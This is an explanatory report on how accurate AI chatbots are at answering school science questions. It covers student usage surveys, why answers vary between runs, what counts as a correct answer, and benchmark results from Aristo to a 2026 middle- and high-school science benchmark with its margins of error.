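# Can AI systems be trusted to answer school science questions, and how should their accuracy be reported?

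## How students get science answers from AI systems

An AI chatbot is a computer program that replies to typed questions in ordinary prose. Many school students now use chatbots for homework and read the replies before any teacher has seen them.

A 13-year-old whose worksheet asks why it is colder in winter might type the question into ChatGPT on a phone, get two paragraphs back and copy the first onto the worksheet. The correct explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, which gives the student's half of the planet sunlight at a lower angle and shorter days for part of the year. A paragraph with the wrong explanation, that the Earth is farther from the Sun in winter, would read equally well, even though the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter.

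An *unreviewed answer* is one that a student reads before any teacher has checked it. The teacher may mark the worksheet on Friday, but by then the student has read the explanation and perhaps learned it, so the winter paragraph counts as unreviewed even if the teacher corrects it later.

### How common this is

In spring 2026, the survey organisation NORC asked 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 about AI and schoolwork. *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), published by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for children, reports the results. Seven in ten teens said they used AI tools for schoolwork. Of those users, 25% (roughly one in six of all teens) said they get an answer and use it as it is, and 43% said they finish an assignment themselves and then ask the AI tool whether their answer is correct.

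A Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025 found a lower figure. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of teens had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, and that 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with that help. Growth in use over half a year may explain some of the gap, but the questions also differed. Pew asked about chatbots, while NORC asked about all AI tools, including writing assistants such as Grammarly. Neither survey gives a separate figure for science, and both depend on what teenagers were willing to report.

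Younger children also use AI for schoolwork. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 81% of 9- to 12-year-olds use AI in some form and 74% of those users get help with schoolwork from it. That is about 60% of all 9- to 12-year-olds.

### How a language model produces an answer

The chatbot uses a *language model*, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. (The units are actually "tokens", which are words or pieces of words.) The chatbot's software picks one word using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. It repeats this until the reply is complete.

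Suppose the reply so far is "It is colder in winter because the Earth is". To use invented numbers, the model might assign "tilted" a 90% probability of coming next, "farther" 3%, and other words the rest. The software usually picks "tilted", but occasionally it picks "farther". The most likely continuation is then "from the Sun", followed by a well-formed paragraph about distance and heat. Because each later word fits the words before it, one bad pick can produce a coherent but wrong explanation.

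The probabilities come from training. In the first and largest stage, a company adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the function, so that the model gets better at predicting the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text provides only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling and punctuation follow regular patterns, so a model trained on enough text rarely makes mistakes in them. But it can't use patterns to work out an isolated fact that few documents mention. OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one of their own doctoral dissertations and got three different titles, all wrong.

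A question about the cause of winter is much easier for an AI system than one about an obscure dissertation, because many texts explain why winter happens. But some of those texts presumably repeat the popular mistake that winter comes when the Earth is farther from the sun, and the training does not mark it as a mistake.

Companies then train their models further to make the replies helpful and correct. Many chatbots can also search the web or work through intermediate steps before replying. This has greatly reduced errors, and the better models now answer most questions on school science tests correctly. Errors remain, partly because the usual tests of AI models reward guessing over saying "I don't know."

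Students cannot judge whether an answer is correct by how well it is written. A classmate who is unsure about the seasons tends to hesitate or trail off, so listeners can give the answer less weight. A chatbot's reply can have the same even tone whether it is right or wrong. In *Before the First Bell*, a post for science teachers on the National Science Teaching Association's blog, Bennett and Royce (2026) write that "fluency is not the same as accuracy" and warn of replies that leave out important variables, invent data or cite references that do not exist. A *confidently wrong answer* is one given with no sign of doubt. Researchers often call these errors "hallucinations".

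### Why the same question can get different answers

If two students in one class ask the winter question in identical words, they'll probably get different paragraphs, mainly because the software picks each word by a weighted random draw. A setting called *temperature* controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable words. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at zero the software should always take the most likely word, while above zero the choice is partly random. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports repeated runs of two small and now fairly old models. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

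Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove this variation. In the same experiments, about a quarter of the runs of one model, gpt-4o-mini, still gave distinct texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traced the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracts the huge number, it can get 0, but if it subtracts the huge number from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A busy server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the arithmetic. When two candidates for the next word are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, so a student's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

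When a question is repeated, the content of an AI system's answer usually stays the same even if the wording changes, but sometimes the content changes too. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) asked nine models more than 2,000 school science questions, three times each. (A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, which researchers use to score and compare AI systems.) Scores based on the majority of the three replies were 1 to 5 percentage points higher than scores based on the first reply alone, so on some questions the first reply was marked wrong and the other two right. Another language model marked the replies, and some of the variation may come from inconsistent marking.

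Asking the same question again doesn't reliably expose an error either. *Why language models hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article of the same title, describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 in ten separate attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". The model answered "2" or "3" each time, although the word contains one D.

This makes chatbot answers harder for a teacher to check than a textbook. The whole class reads the same textbook paragraph on winter, so a teacher who finds a mistake in it can correct it once. But a teacher who tries the winter question on a chatbot the evening before class has checked only one reply, and the students will get different ones.

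### Three routes to an answer

In Common Sense Media's survey of teens, 68% of those who use AI for schoolwork go to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. The company that runs the chatbot decides which models a user can have, often based on whether the user pays. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), a guide to the free version, lists GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, as the only one available to free accounts as of August 2026. OpenAI had just made Luna the default for those users, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026), while paying subscribers could use another model, Sol. OpenAI has since added GPT-6 models, and access to models and features still varies by plan.

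These changes can affect how often students see errors. OpenAI reported that answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with the model it replaced, and 68% less common with Sol. Its test used financial, medical and legal prompts, so the figures can't be applied to school science. Still, two classmates using the same app may get answers from different models, and a student's model may change over the summer holidays without the student choosing it.

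A teacher normally sees only the finished homework, not the student's conversation with the AI, unless the student chooses to show it. The conversation is in the student's own account, usually on the student's own device. In Common Sense Media's survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 78% of those who use AI do so on a phone, computer or tablet of their own.

AI tutors such as Khanmigo are services for learners, often built on another company's language model. The tutor's supplier chooses the model, gives it standing instructions (such as to offer a hint before the answer) and may add course material. Students see the tutor's name but may be unable to tell which model it uses. The supplier can give teachers access to the conversations, but schools have to ask whether a particular product offers this. Only 14% of teens who use AI for schoolwork use a tutor of this kind. Among 9- to 17-year-olds, 38%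 have at some point used an AI learning tool, a broader category that includes AI features inside school apps.

A school that wants a tutor can also choose the model itself instead of leaving the choice to a supplier. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters its maker has published, so a school can run it on its own computers. Schroeder and colleagues favour this for privacy, and note that a small enough model can run on each student's own machine, so the student's data never leaves it. The teacher still can't see a conversation that stays on a student's laptop, just as they can't see one on a phone.

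The third route is web search, where students may use AI without meaning to. Search engines such as Google now place an AI-written summary among their results. Three quarters of 9- to 17-year-olds have used or come across these summaries, more than have used chatbots. When stuck on schoolwork, 12% of teens first run a web search with such a summary available, slightly more than the 10% who first open an AI tool. The search company chooses the model, and the teacher cannot see the exchange.

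A summary with links beside it is still written by a language model, though it can look like a report of what the linked pages contain. The error analysis in *Why language models hallucinate* also applies to models that search and retrieve documents. *What students should check before trusting an AI answer* (2026), a news item on advice from the literacy professor Mary McVee, warns that a working link can lead to a page that gives a different answer from the chatbot's.

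Schools can block some of these routes, but with limited effect. New York City has suspended student-facing generative AI through eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year, which would cover most 13-year-olds. Among teens who use AI for schoolwork, 44% have been blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of those teens got around the block by switching to a personal device, where the school could not see the exchange.

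### What a teacher's review does

A teacher who reads "the Earth is farther from the Sun" on a worksheet crosses it out, and if the same answer appears on six worksheets, may spend ten minutes on it with the whole class. Science teachers also catch less obvious faults. Bennett and Royce give the examples of an AI-made picture of an atom at the wrong scale and a graph on which the AI tool has changed the units or dropped an outlier.

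Review also fits the answer to the course. A correct paragraph on winter can still be of little use to a 13-year-old if it uses trigonometry the class has not learned or leaves out the unit's main idea. A little evidence suggests that AI systems are weaker judges of this. Schroeder and colleagues had a language model write their questions and answers, and kept only those that three other models had approved for both accuracy and fit with the Next Generation Science Standards, which many American schools follow. A co-author who had taught for ten years then reviewed 240 of these approved items and found that their match with the standards was imperfect. This was one person's review of test questions, so it is only weak evidence about replies to students.

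A correct answer can also hide confusion. A student can write that seasons happen "because of the tilt" but believe that the tilt matters because it brings one half of the Earth nearer the Sun. A teacher can discover this by asking one more question. A copied paragraph doesn't show the teacher what the student thinks, since the words are not the student's.

When no teacher reviews an answer, the student loses a useful but patchy check. Teachers mark in a hurry, some share the misconceptions they are supposed to correct, and plenty of homework gets only a glance.

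Some schools now try to teach students to do part of the checking themselves. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) describes a training session in Charleston, South Carolina, where an instructor had an AI tool draw a world map and the audience laughed at the result, which labeled Mali "Mail". That error is easy to spot, but a student could miss the error in the claim that winter comes because Earth is farther from the Sun. This teaching also hasn't reached everyone. Only 26% of teens told Common Sense Media that a teacher had discussed in class how to tell whether information from AI is accurate. In the survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, where the question was looser and covered hearing this from "your school or a teacher", 51% said they had.

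It therefore matters a good deal how often the answers are right, and what students and teachers know about that. *Accuracy* is the share of a stated set of questions that a system answers correctly, and the *error rate* is the share it answers incorrectly. Questions the system declines to answer count separately. *Disclosure* is anything a supplier or a system tells users about how often, or where, the system is wrong. How far can a student rely on a science answer that no teacher has checked, and what should the supplier tell students and teachers about the chance that it is wrong?

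## What makes a school science answer correct

Any figure for accuracy rests on somebody's decision about which answers to count as correct. In school science that decision is harder than it looks, because an answer can go wrong in at least five ways. Take the question "Why does ice float on water?" A marker could check an answer for:

- *Factual truth*: whether each statement in it is true. "Ice is denser than water" is false.
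- *Completeness*: whether it covers what the question asks for. "Because ice is less dense" is true, but if the question asks for an explanation in terms of particles, the student also needs to write that water molecules sit farther apart in ice than in liquid water.
- *Sound reasoning*: whether the reasons support the conclusion. "Ice is less dense than water because it is colder" joins two true statements with a bad "because", since most substances get denser as they cool.
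- *Fit to the grade*: whether a student of that age can follow it. A paragraph on hydrogen bonds in a hexagonal lattice is true and no use to a seven-year-old.
- *Fit to the course*, or to its mark scheme (the list of points that earn marks). In a unit on forces, the teacher may want to read that the upward push of the water balances the weight of the ice.

A fully correct answer passes all five tests. The answer "Because ice is less dense" is true, but it fails the completeness test if the question asked about particles.

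Most marking merges the five into one score. Benchmarks usually compare each answer with a *reference answer*, the answer that a benchmark or mark scheme treats as correct. *FrontierScience* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level problems, instructs its AI judge to grade only against the scoring guide, even if the judge thinks the guide is wrong. Human examiners follow much the same rule, because thousands of students should get the same treatment. But "correct" then means "matches the mark scheme", and a mark scheme can differ from the truth, either by mistake or on purpose.

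### Electrons as orbiting planets

Suppose a 15-year-old in England asks a chatbot what electrons do in an atom, and it answers that they orbit the nucleus like planets around the Sun. Physicists gave up this picture about a century ago. McKagan, Perkins and Wieman (2007) point out in *Why we should teach the Bohr model and how to teach it* that an electron circling the nucleus this way would spiral into it within about a hundred-billionth of a second. In the modern theory, the electron is a cloud of probability around the nucleus and follows no path.

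The planetary answer would still earn a mark in GCSE chemistry, which students in England take at about 16. Physics and Maths Tutor's *A Simple Atomic Model* reproduces a mark scheme with a mark for "electrons orbit the nucleus". Examiners may also accept "shells" or "energy levels", the term in *4.1 Atomic structure and the periodic table*, the exam board AQA's outline of the course. The expected answer is different at A-level, two years later. CCHSG's *Electron Structure* (2026), one school's list of objectives for the course, includes defining an orbital as a region around the nucleus that can hold up to two electrons.

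A fair marker would give a GCSE student the mark for saying that electrons orbit the nucleus like planets, but not an A-level student. If the question is what electrons really do, that answer is wrong at any level.

Markers could differ here because teachers disagree about which model to teach. McKagan and colleagues describe a group of local high school teachers who could not agree on this, so their district's standards leave it out. Researchers disagree too. Some think quantum mechanics is too hard for secondary school, while others want teachers to avoid Bohr's model (electrons on fixed circular orbits) because they believe it blocks later learning. McKagan and colleagues think the evidence for this is weak. In the first two semesters of their university course, 23% and 29% of students still used only Bohr's model to describe the hydrogen atom in the final exam, but results were better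 in a later version that did more to compare the models. They had no comparison group because they couldn't persuade any colleague to leave Bohr's model out.

A *simplification* is a false statement that leads students to right answers within the course it is meant for, while an *error* leads them to wrong ones. Only simplifications have a place in a lesson. The planetary atom is a simplification because, although it is false, a student can use it to work out correctly how many electrons are in sodium's outer shell and why sodium reacts so readily. The claim that winter comes because the Earth is farther from the Sun is an error, since a student would conclude from it that Britain and Australia have winter in the same month. This distinction fits the definitions of a scientific model that McKagan and colleagues quote, which are based on usefulness rather than correctness.

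It also matters whether the student knows that an answer is simplified. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Structure of the atom* (2025), a sheet for ages 14 to 16, calls its model "a simple planetary model" and mentions that more complex ones follow after 16. Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, calls a falsehood "transparent" when the speaker makes clear that it isn't true, and observes that teachers often do this, or plan to correct the falsehood in a later lesson. Lepoutre does defend some falsehoods that the audience can't recognise, but the defence covers complex and urgent public questions, such as climate change, on which people are badly informed and others are spreading confusion, and it requires the benefit to outweigh the harm of the false belief left behind. It doesn't extend to homework about atoms, which isn't urgent.

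Flagging doesn't remove all of the difficulty. The philosophical paper *How to Justify Teaching False Science* argues that the conflict between teaching false science and valuing truth can only be partly resolved. Unlike a teacher, who can leave the correction until next year, a chatbot answering a single homework question can't count on another lesson. It seems fair to expect the flag in the answer itself, where it takes one sentence.

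### "Heavier things fall faster"

In a vacuum, everything falls with the same acceleration, *g*, about 9.8 metres per second squared, so the claim that heavier objects fall faster is false. In air, an object of mass *m* that meets air resistance *D* accelerates at *g* − *D*/*m*. Two balls of the same size and shape meet the same resistance at the same speed, so the heavier ball loses less of its acceleration. A table-tennis ball and a golf ball are nearly the same size, but the golf ball has about 17 times the mass. At 5 metres per second, air resistance reduces the table-tennis ball's acceleration by roughly a third and the golf ball's by about 2%, so the golf ball lands first if both are dropped from an upstairs window.

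The rule isn't reliable in air either. A parachutist is much heavier than a marble and falls more slowly, and a sheet of paper falls faster once someone crumples it, although its weight hasn't changed.

"Heavier things fall faster" should get no marks as a general law. If the question is which of the two balls dropped from the window lands first, "the golf ball" is right, but "because it is heavier" is only half the explanation, which also needs air resistance. If students must ignore air resistance, "the golf ball" is wrong.

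Many questions about falling objects don't specify whether there is air, and markers would disagree about how to grade the answers. A teacher in the middle of a unit on free fall assumes there is none, while a student may be thinking of a real ball dropped from a window. Fusaro (2008), in *Ideal World Versus Real World in Teaching*, uses a class predicting the path of falling objects to introduce the philosopher Catherine Elgin's work on idealised models, and notes that students who see a model fail to match the real world may question the value of learning it. The best answer to a question that doesn't mention air covers both cases in two sentences. A marker who wanted only the vacuum case should accept it, though a strict one might complain that the student hedged.

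### The right cause of winter for the wrong reason

An answer can contain only true statements and still be wrong in its reasoning. One example is "It is colder in winter because the Earth is tilted, which puts our half farther from the Sun." The tilt is the right cause, and in the northern winter it does put the northern half of the Earth a few thousand kilometres farther from the Sun than the southern half. But the Sun is about 150 million kilometres away, so this difference has no noticeable effect on temperature. Winter is colder because the tilt means the Sun is lower in the sky and the days are shorter. A marker who checked only for false statements might accept the answer.

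This answer could get full marks, half marks or none, depending on the marking scheme. *ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026), a collection of marked answers from German schools, distinguishes two kinds of scoring guide. In an additive guide, the marker adds up the points that the answer contains. If the guide gives one mark for the tilt and one for the lower sunlight, this student gets one out of two. In a guide with exclusive levels, the marker chooses a single level for the whole answer, and one careful marker could choose "partially correct" where another chooses "incorrect". On a multiple-choice question with "the tilt of the Earth's axis" among the options, the student gets full marks and nobody sees the reasoning.

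A fair marker would give marks for the tilt but not for the explanation. Some would be harsher and give no marks for the tilt either, on the grounds that a student who gives the wrong reason has not understood the tilt at all.

### True but beside the point

In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT to explain the movement of paper scraps lying at the bottom of a glass of water. After someone stirs the water and takes out the spoon, the scraps rise and then collect in the middle of the bottom.

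According to one reply, stirring creates a current that pushes the scraps up, they sink again because they are denser than water, and they come to rest in the middle through "the natural balancing of the currents". The researchers found no wrong statement in it, which is a little generous, since it opens with the claim that buoyancy causes the whole effect. Its main fault, though, is that "natural balancing" doesn't explain why the scraps end up in the middle, which is the puzzle. In the researchers' own solution, friction slows the water near the bottom of the glass, which sets up a second circulation that runs inward along the bottom and carries the scraps to the centre.

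This counts as a failure of completeness, and it is easy to miss because little in the answer is wrong. A separate score for relevance wouldn't necessarily catch it. *SciEducator* (2025), a project on explaining science videos, uses an AI judge to score whether an answer belongs to the right subfield, "regardless of correctness". The reply about the scraps is entirely about fluids, so it would probably get full marks for relevance. A marker needs a list of the points that a good answer must contain, including the inward flow.

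### Fit to the grade

*EDUADAPT* (Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed, 2025) tested whether language models can give science answers suited to a student's age. The researchers used a language model, Phi-4, to sort passages by grade from Wikipedia articles in nine subjects, including computer science and geography. Only about 14% of the passages suited grades 1 to 5. Phi-4 then wrote multiple-choice and open questions from the passages, with separate instructions for grades 1–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9–12 that drew on the Next Generation Science Standards. It also rated its questions from 1 to 10 on five criteria, such as clarity and fit to the grade. The researchers kept the 47,734 questions, out of about 166,000, that scored at least 8 on every criterion.

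Three people with experience in educational content then reviewed about 1,000 of the test questions. They rated the questions for the youngest children lower than Phi-4 did and agreed with each other less about them. Those questions averaged 7.7 in their ratings, against 8.9 for grades 9–12. Few teachers would recognise some of the published examples as part of their science course. One question for six- to eight-year-olds asks what the Ely Limestone preserves (fossils), and one for grades 6–8 asks why Apple changed the case of the Apple II computer.

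Naeem and colleagues gave the test questions to nine open-weight models, the largest of which was Mistral-Small-24B, and named the student's grade in each prompt. Three other language models compared the written answers with the reference answers and scored them from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness, clarity and how well they matched in vocabulary, concepts and scientific terms. The researchers also read 60 answers from three of the nine models to see what had gone wrong.

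| Grades | Mistral-Small-24B, multiple choice | Mistral-Small-24B, written answers (out of 10) | Faults in the sample from three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 86.2% | 6.2 | Simple, friendly wording, but invented details and omissions |
| 3–5 | 85.8% | 7.1 | Clear wording, but factual errors and drift away from the question |
| 6–8 | 80.5% | 7.7 | Fluent, but with factual errors from the two smaller models and too much explanation from the largest |
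| 9–12 | 86.3% | 8.4 | Well organised, but with made-up explanations, especially from the smaller models |

Llama 3 8B began an answer for grades 1–2 with "Yay! Let me tell you a secret!" and then left out that a water dispenser can give hot water as well as cold, which was half of the answer. For grades 3–5, Gemma 2B described the filter in a steam iron as preventing rust, when it removes minerals from tap water.

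All nine models got their lowest written scores for grades 1–2 and their highest for grades 9–12. Naeem and colleagues conclude that models struggle to adapt to young children. That may be right, but the marking probably explains part of the gap. One question for grades 1–2 was "What should you avoid to stay healthy?", and the reference answer was to avoid touching people who are sick. Mistral's answer listed too much junk food, unwashed hands, too little sleep and too little exercise. This was good advice that a child could follow, but it got 3 out of 10 for correctness. The judges' instructions defined correctness as both factual accuracy and consistency with the reference answer, so a true answer could lose marks for differing from the reference. References for the youngest children are often a single short sentence, which leaves out many true answers.

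The models have 1.5 to 24 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier. They are older and much smaller than the models behind today's main chatbots, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current systems answer. The marking problem doesn't depend on the model, so a better model could lose marks in the same way.

*Classroom AI* (Oh, Whang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an answer suits the student's grade separately from whether it is correct. The researchers found that a model told to "Answer for 3rd graders" still tends to write above that level. They then trained six versions of GPT-4o-mini, one for each age band from early primary school to adult. On average, the share of answers at the intended level was about 36 percentage points higher than with prompting alone, while accuracy on multiple-choice school questions stayed about the same.

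Oh and colleagues measured grade level with seven readability formulas, which use features such as sentence length, word length and lists of easy words. But an explanation in easy words can still be hard to understand if the idea is hard. One adult in their survey gave a clear explanation of a networking concept the lowest mark for comprehensibility, because young children would struggle with the concept. The researchers accept that their method does not fully deal with this, so a good readability score only partly shows whether an answer suits a grade.

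### Whether accuracy can still be measured

One could object that this makes "correct" too broad to measure. If the word covers five things, and competent markers can disagree about each of them, it might be better to count matches with an answer key and accept that a few answers will be marked unfairly.

The objection is valid against a single verdict on all five dimensions. Suppose a system passes on each dimension for 95% of questions and the failures are unrelated. It then passes on all five for only 77% of questions (0.95⁵), and that figure doesn't show whether the other 23% of answers were false or merely too hard for the reader. But a marker can score the dimensions separately, and researchers already do this for several of them.

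Sun and colleagues examined 16,572 student answers to 112 questions. Each answer has an overall score for how well it answers the question, and the science answers also have scores for the use of the target concepts and for skills such as reasoning. The overall score had a correlation of 0.79 with the concept scores and 0.63 with the skill scores, so the scores are related but not interchangeable. A student could get the question wrong and still show a good grasp of the concept.

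Agreement between markers ranged from 0.65 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was lower for skills than for concepts in all three sciences, and lowest for skills in chemistry. This level of agreement is good enough to be useful, though small differences between two systems' reasoning scores wouldn't mean much. The markers scored students' answers, but the same kind of guide could be used to score a chatbot's.

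*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring method from outside school science. Its benchmark consists of everyday questions about photographs, each with a checklist of points for a good answer. A point counts 1 if the answer contains it, 0.5 if partly contained, 0 if missing and −2 if contradicted. The total is divided by the number of points, with each contradicted point counted twice. An answer that contains three points out of four and omits the fourth scores 3/4, or 0.75. If it contradicts the fourth point instead, it scores (3 − 2)/(3 + 2), or 0.2. Essential points carry 60% of the final score, so an answer to the paper-scraps puzzle that left out the inward flow would score badly even if every statement in it were true.

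The −2 is a choice, and someone who thinks leaving something out is as harmful as saying something false would choose a different number. But Chen and colleagues publish the number, so a reader who disagrees can change it and rescore the answers.

Separate scoring takes more work than using an answer key, because someone has to write a scoring guide for every question. A marker can judge truth and reasoning without knowing who asked, but needs to know the grade and course to judge grade fit and course fit, and a student who types only a question into a chatbot hasn't given either.

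## How well AI systems score on school science tests

The strongest AI models now get nearly every question on written school science tests right, and small models that can run on a laptop get about four in five. Almost all of these scores count how many answers match a reference answer, so we can learn little from them about whether a 13-year-old could follow the explanations.

### A brief history, 2014 to 2019

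In 2014 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle started Aristo, a project to build a program that could reliably answer school science questions. The first version correctly answered well under half of the multiple-choice questions for fourth graders (about age 9). In 2016 the best system in the field scored only 59.3% on an eighth-grade exam.

A program could earn some of those points just by matching words. It could answer "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" by finding web pages where "barometer" and "pressure" appear together. The institute therefore made a harder test, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, described in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018). The researchers collected 7,787 multiple-choice questions from exams for grades 3 to 9 and tried two simple programs on them. One program searched for web sentences that matched the question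 and an answer option. The other chose the option whose words appeared most often near the words of the question. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set. One of these asks which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" appears unusually often near "hardness", one of the wrong options.

Guessing would score about 25% on the Challenge Set. When the institute published the test, the best system it tried scored 27%, a score that luck could produce.

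*From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reports that Aristo scored 91.6% on New York's eighth-grade science exam and over 83% on the twelfth-grade one. Aristo combined eight programs, and those built on early language models contributed most to its scores.

The scores covered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. The researchers also left out questions that ask for a written answer, nearly all of which come with a diagram. When they added extra wrong options chosen to fool Aristo, its scores fell by about 10%. In one mistake, Aristo chose astronomical units, which suit distances inside the solar system, instead of light years as the best unit for distances to other solar systems.

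In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got 96.3% on the Challenge Set, which left later models little room to score higher. Developers still use the set to compare smaller open-weight models, as in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026).

### A benchmark based on current school standards

Schroeder and colleagues built a newer test with written answers instead of multiple choice. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and the reference answers. The Next Generation Science Standards cover 12 areas of science and engineering at each level, middle school and high school, and the researchers aimed for 100 questions per area. A third of the questions test recall ("What is an ecosystem service?"), a third test understanding of concepts (how an invasive species makes native populations shrink), and a third require applying an idea.

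Software then removed near-duplicates and questions outside a set reading level (grades 5 to 9 for middle school). A language model checked whether each question was appropriate. These steps removed 4,433 middle school candidates and 1,770 high school ones, and Claude wrote replacements. Three models (Nemotron 3 Super, Gemini Flash 3 and OSS 120b) then judged whether each answer was accurate and fitted its standard. The researchers kept only the questions that all three approved, which left 1,078 for middle school and 1,150 for high school.

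Nine open-weight models answered every question three times, all with the same instructions. Nemotron 3 Super marked the replies. Answers to recall questions were marked right or wrong, while other answers could also earn half a mark. An empty reply or a refusal scored zero, like a wrong answer, but the researchers also tracked refusals separately.

| Model | Middle school, first try | High school, first try | Middle school, majority of three | High school, majority of three |
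|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS 120b | 98% | 98% | 99% | 100% (rounded) |
| Gemma 4 31b | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30b | 97% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| OSS 20b | 94% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70b | 93% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27b | 92% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 91% | 91% | 95% | 97% |
| Granite 3.3 8b | 83% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 80% | 78% | 84% | 83% |

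In most of the names, the number before the "b" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The two smallest models scored lowest, but among the rest, larger models did not always score higher. OSS 20b beat Llama 3.3 70b, a model more than three times as large. Gemma 4 31b beat Gemma 3 27b, a slightly smaller model from the previous generation. A school that picked the largest model its computers could run might not get the most accurate one.

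The first-try columns apply to a student who asks once and copies the reply. Llama 3.1 8b would give that student a wrong or incomplete answer to about one question in five.

Llama 3.1 8b's errors were also concentrated in certain topics. Even with the majority vote, which overstates its accuracy, it scored only 66% on the high school questions about the Earth's place in the universe, 68% on the Earth's systems and 73% on matter. It scored 94% or more on engineering design and on human effects on the Earth. Its lowest middle school score was 70%, again on the Earth's place in the universe. The standards assign the seasons to that area, so the model was weakest in the area that includes the winter question. Granite 3.3 8b had low scores in some of the same areas. Both models did better on recall than on the other two types of question, while the best models did about equally well on all three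 types and in every area.

The gain from the majority vote suggests what kind of errors a model makes. If a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, independently on each try, at least two of its three replies will be right for 89.6% of questions (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Llama 3.1 8b rose only from 80% to 84% on the middle school questions, so most of its errors must be on questions that it tends to get wrong every time, and asking again would not help much. On the high school questions, Mistral Small rose from 91% to 97%, close to the 98% or so expected if its errors were independent. Its errors there seem to be mostly slips that a second or third try would correct. The half marks make this comparison rough.

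### How much of a score is luck

The 1,150 high school questions are a sample of the questions someone could have written from the same standards, so another sample would have given a slightly different score. If a model's accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 98% on 1,150 questions has a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points either way. For the same score on the 97 high school questions about engineering design, the margin is 2.8 points, which would put the top of the range above 100%. The simple formula behind these margins works badly for scores so close to 100%. The Wilson interval works better and gives a range of about 93% to 99.5% for the 97 questions. A supplier that advertised "98% accurate in engineering design" based on those questions could not rule out an error rate of 7%.

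Differences of a point or two between the best models' topic scores are therefore probably noise. Llama 3.1 8b's weak topics are too far below its overall score to be noise. Its 66% is based on 95 questions, which gives a margin of about 9.5 points, but it is 17 points below the model's overall high school score of 83% by majority vote. Aristo's 91.6% is based on 119 questions and has a margin of about 5 points.

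Comparisons between two models are more precise when both answer the same questions, since neither gets an easier set. Schroeder and colleagues compared OSS 20b and Nemotron 3 Nano this way. Nemotron's lead of about three points on the middle school questions was statistically significant, but its lead of about one point on the high school questions was not.

These margins account only for chance in which questions were selected, not for marking mistakes or differences between the test questions and the ones students ask.

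### What the human check found

A language model wrote this test, three others approved it and one of those three marked it, so a human check matters more than usual. The co-author who had taught science reviewed 120 questions from each level. She found no wrong reference answers, but four questions did not fit their standard, including the two quoted above on ecosystem services and invasive species. Both are reasonable science questions, but the standard for the invasive species question requires students to use mathematical representations, and the question has none.

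None of the 240 questions included a diagram or a graph, and none asked the student to interpret data. Where a standard called for mathematics, the questions often described the relationship in words. Aristo's test had the same gap seven years earlier. This gap is one reason students may encounter more errors than they would expect from the scores.

Some of the benchmark's 2,228 reference answers could still be wrong, even though a check of 240 found no errors. If a fraction *f* were wrong, the chance of a random sample of 240 missing all of them would be (1 − *f*)²⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 1.25%. The *rule of three* approximates this limit: after *n* checks with no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Here 3/240 is 1.25%, or about 28 wrong answers among the 2,228.

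The rule also assumes that the reviewer would notice every fault. She saw each question together with its answer, and it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to work one out independently and compare the two. A second reviewer who answered the questions before seeing the given answers would have made the check stronger.

### Why most of the questions no longer separate models

A test can rank models only through questions that some models get right and others get wrong. Schroeder and colleagues call a question "trivial" if at least 95% of the models' answers to it were correct. Their figures for each area and question type imply that about 70% of the benchmark is trivial, including every high school recall question on engineering design. The ranking therefore depends on the other 30% or so, and mostly reflects how far the weaker models fall behind.

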